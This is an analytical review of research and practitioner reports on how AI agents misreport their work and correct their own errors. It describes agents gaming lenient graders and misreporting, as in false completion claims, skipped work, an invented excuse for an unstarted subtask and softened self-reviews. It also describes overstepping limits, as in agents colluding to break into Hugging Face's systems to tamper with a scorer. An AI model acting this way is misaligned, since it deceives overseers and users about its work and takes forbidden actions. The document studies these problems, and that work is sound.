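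Rewarding a model only for correct answers can increase its overconfidence in some settings. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way with GRPO. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, and its calibration on competition math problems got worse even though its accuracy improved. However, the reward may not be the original source of the overconfidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the stated confidence of three models was already concentrated on a few values before RL began, which helps to explain why overconfidence is hard to correct with later training.

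None of these comparisons varied how easily the grader could be fooled. They mostly used tasks with checkable results, so they provide little evidence about tasks whose results are hard to check.

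## How agents report and review their own work on long tasks

Much of the evidence about hard-to-check tasks comes from people who use agents for them. The most detailed account is an April 2026 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, the organisation's chief scientist, who worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often had one agent plan a large project and start other agents to carry it out, with nobody watching. Greenblatt gives his own examples and impressions, not measured rates, and notes that problems were probably more common and easier to notice because his tasks were unusually hard.

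### Unfinished work and excuses

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could do other work while waiting for something slow, and to let him interrupt it at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt told it to remove the old versions, it removed only some of them and again didn't mention the rest.

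Opus 4.5 tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, where it was more likely to fail and where it was hard to tell whether it had finished. Its reports contained long lists of what it had done. They often mentioned the gaps too, but somewhere easy to miss, such as a limitations section, and without making clear that the model had simply skipped those parts.

When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, the model would reply that it was short of time, although it had no time limit, or that the work could be left for later. Greenblatt tried firmer instructions, then a checklist. He then added a program that let the model stop only after it printed a sentence declaring the checklist complete. The model sometimes printed the sentence even when the checklist was incomplete. If he gave it a budget, it used the budget as a reason to finish early.

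Greenblatt also reports, with less confidence, that the models seemed reluctant to test a program as a whole, even when he asked them to, and preferred narrow tests they could be sure of passing. This observation bears more directly on whether agents avoid learning how their work could fail. He guesses that failed tests tended to come before low rewards in training, but adds that the models may just have poor judgment about testing.

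A commenter on the post says that several times a week, Opus 4.6 breaks a test, calls it a "pre-existing failure" and declines to fix it, almost never checking whether the test was failing before. This is very close to the invented case of the refund feature.

### Asking the agent directly

When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically told him at once that it hadn't. Direct questions revealed other problems too. One agent reported that it had set up some new computers, even though its setup script had printed errors. When Greenblatt found that the machines weren't working and asked about it, the agent said that the script had failed. Another agent wrote questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer but gave away one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, it showed him a neat sample without comment, but it named the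 flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

This has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have known that the work was incomplete and chosen not to say so, which would be concealment rather than motivated reasoning. It may have had the relevant facts in its transcript but not used them when it wrote the report, which would count as motivated reasoning if it overlooks bad news more readily than good. Or it may not have compared its work with the instructions until the question prompted it, which could be just carelessness.

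Different cases fit different readings. The agent that set up the computers already had the errors in its transcript, so it didn't need to investigate to know about them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that looks more like a fresh check. A developer reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". It re-examined the code only after the developer restarted the program and got the same errors. It then found that the code threw away every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had probably not known that its claim was false.

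A pointed question may also suggest an answer. Greenblatt reports that models sometimes take "please look for issues" to mean that there is an issue, and that one repeatedly asked him where the problem was when there was none. So an agent that says no when asked whether it has finished may partly be agreeing with what the question seems to imply. Researchers could measure this effect by asking the same question after tasks the agent did complete and counting how often it wrongly says no.

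There is also some evidence of concealment. An agent that prints "I have completed the checklist" when it hasn't is making a false statement it could easily check, although it may be printing the sentence only to end the task, not to report on its work. A commenter quotes a worse case from Anthropic's published description of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. When a user asked why a subtask was taking so long, the model, which had never started it, invented technical details and said that checking would delay the work. Anthropic's examples came from several versions of the model, which may not include the one it released. Greenblatt writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, so such cases may be rare.

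Researchers could help separate these readings by having the agent answer the question about completeness privately, just before it writes its report. If it answers "no" and then reports the task complete, it is withholding information it has. If its reports become accurate, it probably either had not been consulting the information or had not made the comparison.

### Seeking the appearance of success

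Greenblatt calls the general tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks the models try to look successful across many kinds of task, sometimes at the expense of other aims. He attributes this mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in RL. An agent trained with a lenient grader can learn to skip checks, and it can also learn to skip the parts of a task where failure would be obvious, without saying so.

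He thinks most of the behaviour comes from a mix of habits that earned reward in training, combined with motivated reasoning and confabulation (making up an explanation without realising it). He doesn't think the models have a coherent hidden goal, because a model with a secret plan would be unlikely to reveal the gaps as soon as somebody asked. He also found that the behaviour didn't become arbitrarily extreme. He presents this account as speculative.

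Some of the early stopping has a simpler explanation. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. If attempts that exceeded the window had failed in training, the model would have learned to finish in time. This would explain why it stopped early, but not why it didn't report what was missing.

One commenter reports a small experiment that supports the link to grading. A model played a word game in which pairs of words had to form common phrases, and another model scored its answers. The player learned to earn reward by insisting that its phrases were very common even when they weren't, and it usually didn't mention this in its chain of thought. The experiment shows that an easily fooled grader can teach a model to oversell its answers, but the result may not apply to a task as different as a week-long software project.

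Another comment, from someone who runs a company that uses AI to scan software for security problems, suggests that the bias is toward looking successful rather than toward optimism. When the models can't find a real problem, they report non-issues, such as a missing password on a page that was never meant to have one. A list of problems looks like success in a security scan, whereas an agent that was simply optimistic about code would report too few. However, the models may just be taking the instruction to find problems too literally.

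### Lack of skill or lack of effort

An employee of an AI company accepted most of the observations and said they had changed his mind about how common the behaviour was. But he thought the post left out some good news. A few years earlier, he wrote, people had feared that models this capable would seek power, subvert their training or strategically cover up mistakes. He saw simple learned heuristics instead, which are easier to detect and mainly make the models less useful. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, though he was less sure that OpenAI's models never reason about how to satisfy a grader.

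Other commenters argued that many of the examples lie between misbehaviour and lack of skill. One distinguished an AI that doesn't try very hard from one that tries hard and makes innocent mistakes, and suggested that the innocent mistakes may be more dangerous. People can already see when a model misrepresents easy work, but they might not notice an innocent mistake if the answer looks right to both them and the model.

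Greenblatt says he often can't tell which of the two he is seeing. For example, when a task has complicated constraints, the models tend to relax them. He thinks they partly misunderstand the task and partly make no effort to check, because training didn't penalize this. He found more misbehaviour on harder tasks, but that is consistent with both explanations.

Tasks that require almost no skill would provide more useful evidence. If an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, the difficulty of reading the file can't explain the false claim. The direction of the errors also matters, because an agent that just keeps poor track of its work should sometimes say it left something out when it didn't. If nearly all of its errors make the work look better, lack of skill is a poor explanation. Even then, the agent might only have picked up a habit of ending reports on a positive note, so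 researchers would still need a swap test.

### How often agents oversell

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied a task of this undemanding kind in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review a collection of files, for example to decide whether a payment service was ready for release or to check some mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window. The instructions didn't encourage cheating and asked the agent to report how it had chosen what to review. The researchers then checked the record of the agent's commands to see which files it had read. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

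The study tested twelve models, most of them in 100 runs each. In 68% of runs, the agent didn't look at every file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each report with the list of files the agent had looked at and decided whether the agent had disclosed the gap.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed a full review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
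| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. This share ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling of Sol. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

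This is much better evidence than anecdotes, and lack of skill can't easily explain it. The agent could open the files, and its own transcript showed which ones it had opened. Several models often delegated parts of the review to subagents, so some agents may have believed what their subagents told them. But the GPT models didn't delegate often, and they had some of the highest rates of misleading reports.

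The researchers put every run that covered all the files in one category, whatever its report said, so they could not count agents that read everything but claimed to have read less. The results therefore don't show how much more often agents overstated their coverage than understated it. The results are also consistent with an agent that calls every review complete, without favouring any conclusion about the particular case.

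Yang and colleagues compared 435 agent reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, with the records of the agents' work. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. They also studied 339 such claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a developer challenged them, and 69% of these overstated the success of the work. The share is probably lower among agents' errors in general, because developers have little reason to challenge an agent that understates its success. The sample also can't show how often agents admit errors, because it includes only errors they admitted.

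Sorting out a disputed claim took the developer another 4.3 messages on average, and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

Model developers acknowledge the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (published test reports) for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding work.

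### Judging one's own work more gently

An agent may oversell its work in a report because it has already judged that work too kindly. Kaddour and colleagues found no consistent self-preference, but their judges were fresh copies of the model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested models that judged their work in the same conversation where they had produced it.

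In one study, ten models rated code patches and other actions for correctness or risk. In the baseline version, the action appeared in a user message at the start of a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's own earlier turn, or the model produced it and rated it in a single response. The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own.

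The difference was sometimes large. In one test, comments hidden in the code led a model to write insecure patches. The model was five times as likely to approve such a patch in the conversation where it had written it as in a new one. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

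Ratings rose more for bad work than for good work, so the models also became worse at telling the two apart. In a test on patches for real software, the AUC was 99% in a new conversation, 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one response. Kaddour and colleagues got near-chance results on harder tasks, so the drop in AUC is more informative than its absolute level. Letting the model reason for longer made no consistent difference.

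This comes close to a swap test, because the evidence stays the same and only the apparent author changes. But a claim of authorship alone doesn't seem to cause the bias. When Khullar and colleagues told a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch, its average rating usually stayed within half a point of the ratings it gave when they named another author or none. In the coding tests, the bias largely disappeared when they placed another model's patch in the conversation as if the model had written it. The bias seems to require that the model both produced the work and already committed to it in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues suggest that developers train models to behave like coherent agents, and that this coherence distorts their judgment.

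A model can produce this pattern by staying consistent with its earlier text, without motivated reasoning. The experiment also didn't vary the training reward, so it can't show whether RL creates the bias. It used short tasks and models from 2025 or earlier. Still, it suggests that moving the work into a new conversation before asking for a verdict is an easy precaution.

### Reviewers that believe the report

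Greenblatt regularly used separate agents as reviewers, and they gave him a reasonable picture of fairly simple work. On harder work, review failed in several ways. For example, when the working agent started its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a much milder review. Greenblatt tentatively thinks this comes from the same learned tendency to play down problems. An agent that thinks its work is nearly finished may ask for a quick look instead of a search for serious faults, without planning to weaken the review.

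Other reviewers had proper instructions but believed the working agent's write-up. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. In one project, several agents worked separately on improving a score, and one of them cheated blatantly. Greenblatt asked another agent to merge their approaches and describe the differences. It didn't clearly flag the cheating, and he wasted time improving the combined result. When he asked, it immediately said that one approach was cheating. This agent had no work of its own to protect, so self-attribution can't explain why it didn't clearly flag the cheating earlier.

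*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that persuasive write-ups didn't matter for coding patches. A judge can read a patch in a few minutes, whereas a reviewer of a large research project has to rely more on the write-up. Howe and Carroll found that slanted reasoning sometimes persuaded a weaker reviewing model, which is closer to Greenblatt's experience.

Greenblatt noticed that reviewers judged a project less accurately when the agents running it had already used regular reviews to decide what to work on, presumably because the agents had improved whatever reviewers tend to notice. He estimates that measures tailored to his own projects solved about 80% of one part of the problem and 50% of another.

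### Reasons that agents gave for overstepping

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

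In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the most common reason the agents gave for joining, in their chains of thought, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick or tamper with it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the other agents' research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

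This looks mostly like reward hacking by agents that knew the attack was wrong, not motivated reasoning. They didn't need to convince themselves that it was acceptable. There were also traces of rationalisation. For example, one agent reasoned that it was free to see what some credentials gave access to because the other agents' message board hadn't prohibited it.

The agents in this incident reasoned at length about how to satisfy a scorer, which is more deliberate than the habits Greenblatt described in April. This also casts some doubt on the reassuring view that current models follow only simple heuristics. But about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so their behavior may not be typical of the models people use.

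The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. The transcripts might therefore contain more self-serving reasoning than the investigators reported. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour here is also an unusually well-documented case of a reviewer taking on the views of the agent under review.

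### Greenblatt's forecast

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He put the chance that it would be virtually eliminated at about 45%. He expected faster progress in reducing early stopping for no good reason than in reducing overselling. He also thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

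Anthropic released Opus 4.7 at about the same time as the post and claimed progress on several of these problems. A commenter who tried the model agreed, particularly about the problem of models doing only part of a task.

The later measurements are less encouraging. In September, Smyth and colleagues tested models that included several newer than Opus 4.6. Most of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading, even though the tasks were much easier than Greenblatt's. This counts against virtual elimination of the behaviour by April 2027. It is weaker evidence about whether the behaviour has been greatly reduced, because they didn't test Opus 4.5 or 4.6 for comparison. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which inaccurate reports made up a growing share of developers' problems with agents, but that share would also grow if the other problems became rarer.

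A fixed set of tasks can't show whether Greenblatt's forecast is right, because it concerns tasks that are as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. Models may become honest about tasks they find easy but still oversell their work on tasks at the limit of their abilities. To test the forecast, somebody would have to give the models of spring 2027 much larger projects than his and check the results by hand.

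## Whether learned habits of self-criticism correct the bias

Several of Greenblatt's agents named the flaws in their work as soon as he asked. An agent that had learned to ask itself the same question before every report might identify such flaws without his prompting. Byrnes expects capable AI systems to correct motivated reasoning through such metacognitive habits, which are learned routines for managing one's own thinking.

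### How experience could teach an agent to check

Most people don't fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella. *Valence & Beliefs* explains that they get wet if they're wrong, so experience teaches them to check. Byrnes thinks motivated reasoning is more common in politics because people who are wrong about it usually suffer no direct harm. He suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could help a little.

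For subjects where experience doesn't teach the habit, he recommends changing how the search for errors feels. People can make finding an error less unpleasant, for example by not tying their identity to a belief or by planning how to cope if it proves false. They can also make checking attractive, for example by taking pride in always looking for flaws and spending time with people who admire that. In the widget example, if the thought of failure improved from −5 to −2 and this pride added 3, the designer would keep looking. The advice follows from his model of valence, and he cites no experiments that test it.

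A capable AI might not need the advice. Accurate beliefs are useful for most goals. For example, an agent that wants its software to work will do better if it knows where the software is broken. Byrnes expects a sufficiently smart AI to recognise this, as people do, and either study existing methods for avoiding bias or invent its own. He considers such habits a good enough remedy for wishful thinking, though not a perfect one.

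### Where the habit could fail

A checking habit needs a trigger. If the trigger is the agent's own suspicion of a flaw, reasoning that plays down flaws can also prevent the check. For example, a coding agent that considers a failing test unrelated to its work sees no reason to investigate. A trigger that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion avoids this problem, such as a habit of rerunning every failing test on the old code before reporting. But the agent still chooses how thoroughly to check and when to stop, as people did while waiting for the test strip in Ditto and Lopez's study.

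Training may also teach a model to doubt its work without an obvious cue. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) divided successful corrections into reactive ones, where the model responded to a visible problem such as a contradiction, and proactive ones, where it returned to an earlier step without such a prompt. Ordinary chat models hardly ever made proactive corrections, while models trained to reason at length made them consistently. Models still recovered mainly through reactive correction, which can't help with an error that produces no contradiction. The researchers counted only attempts that ended in a correct answer, so the counts don't show how often a model doubted a step that was right.

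Checking also takes time and effort away from the work. An agent can limit this by checking only where a mistake would be serious, and the earlier calculation showed that checking is worth the effort if the grader catches enough flaws. But models may not choose well when to check. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models reviewed their answers more often on easy maths problems than on hard ones. The models took longer to reach a first answer on the hard problems, though, so they may have done some of their checking before answering.

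The umbrella example works because feedback is quick, but the bias probably does the most harm where feedback is slow or missing. An agent that writes a ten-year research strategy may never learn that the strategy was flawed. Byrnes's best reply is that a capable agent can learn the habit where errors show up quickly, understand why it works, and apply it to other subjects without having to suffer for its errors in each one.

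Evidence from humans gives this reply limited support, since people rarely apply lessons in good reasoning to new topics. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd argues that the bias remains strong even among people who study AI risk, though their field values truth-seeking and is relatively aware of bias. This is one insider's opinion, but it suggests that knowing about the bias isn't enough to correct it. The reply also assumes that an agent needs accurate beliefs about its work to achieve its goals. If training has taught an agent to look successful, the agent may benefit more from accurate beliefs about the grader than about its work.

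An agent can also perform a check whose result is decided in advance. Greenblatt's model printed that its checklist was complete when it wasn't. Khursheed and colleagues' models often discussed their rules only to argue that the rules didn't apply. But researchers can expose an empty check fairly easily by planting known errors. If the agent's checks never find or repair any, the habit isn't working.

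### Scripts that make an agent look for contrary evidence

Developers could also build the habit into the program that runs the agent. Herd proposed this on LessWrong when a reader asked how to design a language model agent without motivated reasoning, which he had called the most damaging human bias. He expected such agents to have less of the bias than people, because they probably wouldn't choose their thoughts by predicted value. But he thought they would inherit some of it from human text and from the preferences of the people who rated their answers in training.

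In Herd's proposal, a script calls the model several times in a fixed order. One call is used to judge whether a question is important enough for extra scrutiny. If it is, further calls look for evidence and arguments against the conclusion the agent favours. Herd thought the bias accumulates through the agent's choices about which evidence to examine, so lowering its confidence afterwards wouldn't be enough. The agent would have to go back and consider as much evidence against its conclusion as it had considered for it, which would take a lot of computation.

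The reader pointed out that a person could keep a note on their desk saying "spend ten minutes on the evidence against", but that such notes don't help very much, and asked why they would work better for agents. Herd answered that people have to care enough to form the habit, whereas a program can make the check every time. He added that most people have little reason to care, because on abstract questions that don't affect their lives, ten more minutes looking for counterevidence is usually a waste of time, and agreeing with friends and family often serves them better.

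The reader then asked how training would affect the script. Training would create pressure against the script if it lowered the agent's score, and if it raised the score, the model should learn something similar without it. Herd doubted that developers would train whole agents this way, because long tasks require so much computing power. He also thought that checks reserved for important questions would hardly affect performance. The two eventually agreed that some such training was likely, but that it was unclear how much.

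Developers now train agents with RL on whole tasks, as the Tmax researchers did with work in a computer terminal, so the worry applies to current agents. But the reader's dilemma assumes that the score measures what the user wants. If the grader is lenient, the model might never learn a useful check unless it is told to make one. Developers can also add a script after training, when reward can no longer work against it. A script still can't make the model carry out each step in earnest. Bug-finding prompts, which are close to what Herd proposed, lowered judges' confidence more clearly than they improved the judges' ability to spot bad code.

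### When a model reviews its own answer

A review can find an error, repair it, only confirm the existing answer, or make a correct answer wrong. The change in accuracy after a review combines all of these outcomes, so two models with the same change may have reviewed their work very differently.

Early claims about self-correction were optimistic, partly because some researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested models without this help. The models answered a question, reviewed the answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds.

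| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of review | When the correct answer decided when to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. It changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. When the experiment used the correct answers to decide when to stop revision, the model fixed about a third of its wrong answers, though some of those fixes may have been lucky second tries. It therefore had some ability to fix errors but couldn't tell which answers needed fixing.

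The wording of the review prompt also mattered. When the researchers told Llama 2 that its answer might be right or wrong and asked it to report any serious problems, its maths accuracy fell from 62% to 43.5% after one round. When they asked it to verify the answer and explain, accuracy fell only to 58%. A request to look for problems may lead a model to invent some. To prevent this, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) instructs its critic to flag an error only if it can identify a specific mistake.

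Huang and colleagues also compared debate with voting on the maths problems. Several copies of GPT-3.5 debated one another's answers, producing nine answers per problem, and reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. So even when review helps, generating more independent answers may be a better use of computing power.

These models are now old, and their developers had not trained them to review their work. In the experiment, instructing them to correct themselves did not give them the skill, but training might.

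### How SCoRe trained a second attempt

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini models attempt each problem twice. Between attempts, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when a product was divided by 7. On its first attempt, it correctly reduced the product to 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On its second, it gave the correct answer, 3.

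The model was first trained to imitate examples of successful corrections. Some versions kept changing right answers to wrong ones, while others hardly changed anything. One version became better at correcting a fixed set of old errors but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Ordinary RL also failed, even when the researchers rewarded only the second attempt. The same network writes both attempts, so training improved them together. A model can earn the reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and both strategies can score equally well on the training problems. The model increasingly used the second strategy and soon rarely changed its answer.

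SCoRe trains a model in two stages to discourage it from repeating its first answer. The first stage rewards the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. The first attempts therefore stay about as unreliable as before, and the model has to learn to change wrong answers because repeating them loses reward.

In the second stage, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁) to the second, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second attempts (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Changing a wrong answer to a right one therefore adds α to the second attempt's reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and the bonus is zero if both attempts are right or both are wrong.

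| Model | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repaired | Broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Maths, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Coding, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Coding, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In maths, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, so the model had mostly learned to leave correct work alone. It still repaired only 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%. In coding, the training did teach repair, as the share of all problems that the model repaired nearly doubled.

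Both parts of the method helped. In maths, the gain between attempts fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. SCoRe also made better use of computing power than the debates did. With a budget of 32 answers per problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while spending half the budget on corrections raised it by 10.5.

Rewarding improvement can encourage a model to make mistakes it can later fix. With α = 2, for example, a pair of attempts earns 2 if both are right but 3 if only the second is, so the model does best by getting the first wrong if training credits that attempt with the bonus as well. Kumar and colleagues' results show no sign of this, since first attempts became more accurate in maths and only slightly less accurate in coding.

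*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) shows that a milder form of the problem arises without any bonus. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability a, and its review corrects a share ρ of wrong answers but changes a share δ of right answers to wrong ones. Its final accuracy is ρ + a(1 − ρ − δ). If ρ is 0.6 and δ is 0.1, a right first answer raises the chance of a right final answer by only 30 percentage points, so the model has less incentive to get the first answer right. When the researchers trained models this way on questions about videos, review went from reducing accuracy to improving it, but first answers didn't improve. An agent that learns to rely on later checks may likewise put less care into its original plan.

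### Reflection that mostly confirms

Later reasoning models often review their answers unprompted. Kang and colleagues studied eight such models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to mark each possible final answer in a chain of thought, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the marks. The researchers treated everything after the first answer as reflection and compared each answer with the next.

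More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures make reflection look less useful than it is. A model that is usually right should usually confirm its answer, and one that repeats a right answer six times adds several confirmations to the count. The share of wrong answers that reflection corrects is more informative. When Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so continuing to think corrected about a fifth of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong. This may overstate the benefit, because the program that detected first answers could make mistakes and stop the model too early. Kang and colleagues also didn't count corrections made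 before the first answer, when much of the useful checking may happen.

Their comparison of two models before and after RL is more informative about whether reward teaches self-correction. First answers became 7.7 points more accurate in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the benefit from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Kumar and colleagues had to work around a similar failure, in which training improved the first attempt instead of the review.

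Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on different kinds of examples. Some datasets contained only examples in which a wrong answer was later repaired, and others only examples in which a right answer was confirmed. After training, the models repaired wrong answers about equally often, roughly 4% to 6% of the time per reflection. Training on examples with more reflection improved accuracy, but almost entirely by improving first answers. The researchers suggest that reflection exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, adds that RL helps models that already check and backtrack, while models without these habits gain little from it.

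Sometimes a model acknowledges an error without repairing it. *FoE* (2026) found that reflection in RL-trained models removed only a small part of their errors. When the researchers inserted a message signalling an error, some models edited the wording but kept the same faulty logic, which the paper calls "fake correction". This was more common in a model's later solutions to a problem than in its first.

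Conversely, a model can work around an error without visibly correcting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into the chains of thought of several of DeepSeek's R1 models. On school maths problems, the models openly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer while leaving the error in their reasoning. Another model, Qwen3-4B, openly recovered from 43% of the errors in these problems and 82% in a harder set. Counting visible corrections can therefore miss many repairs, and a reader of the R1 models' reasoning would find an error with no sign that the model had worked around it.

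### The same error in the model's own text

Models can fail to correct an error in their own writing even if they would correct it in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In the simplest case, the error was that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected this when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when it appeared in the model's own reply.

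Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as 1 minus the ratio of the success rate on the model's own errors to the success rate on the user's. For example, one model reached the right answer in 69.2% of cases when the error was the user's and 59.9% when the error was its own, which gives a blind spot of 13%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that weren't trained to reason at length was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text.

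When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot fell by 89%. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it achieved with thinking on. The models evidently could correct these errors but usually didn't. Because the benchmark contains only wrong answers, these results don't show how often the word would lead models to abandon right ones. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this could be a serious problem.

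Training data may explain the blind spot without any appeal to motive. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in datasets used to train models. The typical example for ordinary chat models contained none, compared with 30 in one large collection of reasoning text and 170 in another. A chat model may simply have learned to end an answer without going back over it. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though the tests were in maths and nearly all the examples were on other subjects.

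Most of the errors in this test were not the model's own. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch. Some of the successes could also have come from getting another attempt. Either way, presenting these errors as the user's didn't help models catch most of them.

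An outside monitor that points out errors is useful but not sufficient, because a model may still fail to correct them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes that four open models failed mainly because they didn't detect their errors as they reasoned. When the researchers inserted expressions of uncertainty into the text, the models tended to move away from mistaken paths. But even when the models had the location of an error, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

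Knowing where an error is can still greatly narrow the search for a better answer. Suppose a solution takes ten steps with two choices at each, and only one of the 1,024 possible solutions is right. Learning that one complete solution is wrong leaves 1,023 possibilities. Learning that its first mistake was at the third step settles the first three choices and leaves 128. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) develops this idea mathematically and treats reflection as a diagnosis of where the reasoning went wrong. An agent that concludes only "this could be wrong" gets much less information from its review.

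*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that a model's network may also hold information about its errors that its self-assessment can't use. Akrasia means acting or believing against one's own better judgement. The paper also describes evidence that models become more confident in an answer when they see that they gave it earlier, yet give contrary advice more weight than an ideal reasoner would. A habit of asking itself "is this right?" could therefore make a model more confident, while the same doubt from someone else could make it give up its answer too easily.

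### From maths problems to plans

None of these studies directly tests whether self-criticism corrects motivated reasoning. A model solving a maths problem usually has no reason to prefer one number to another, and the researchers didn't reward different copies for reaching opposite answers. The results show how well models correct ordinary errors, but a model could do that well and still be too lenient towards a conclusion it had learned to favour. A better test would train copies of a model to self-correct, reward them for opposite verdicts on the same plan, and measure whether their verdicts moved closer together than those of copies without the self-correction training.

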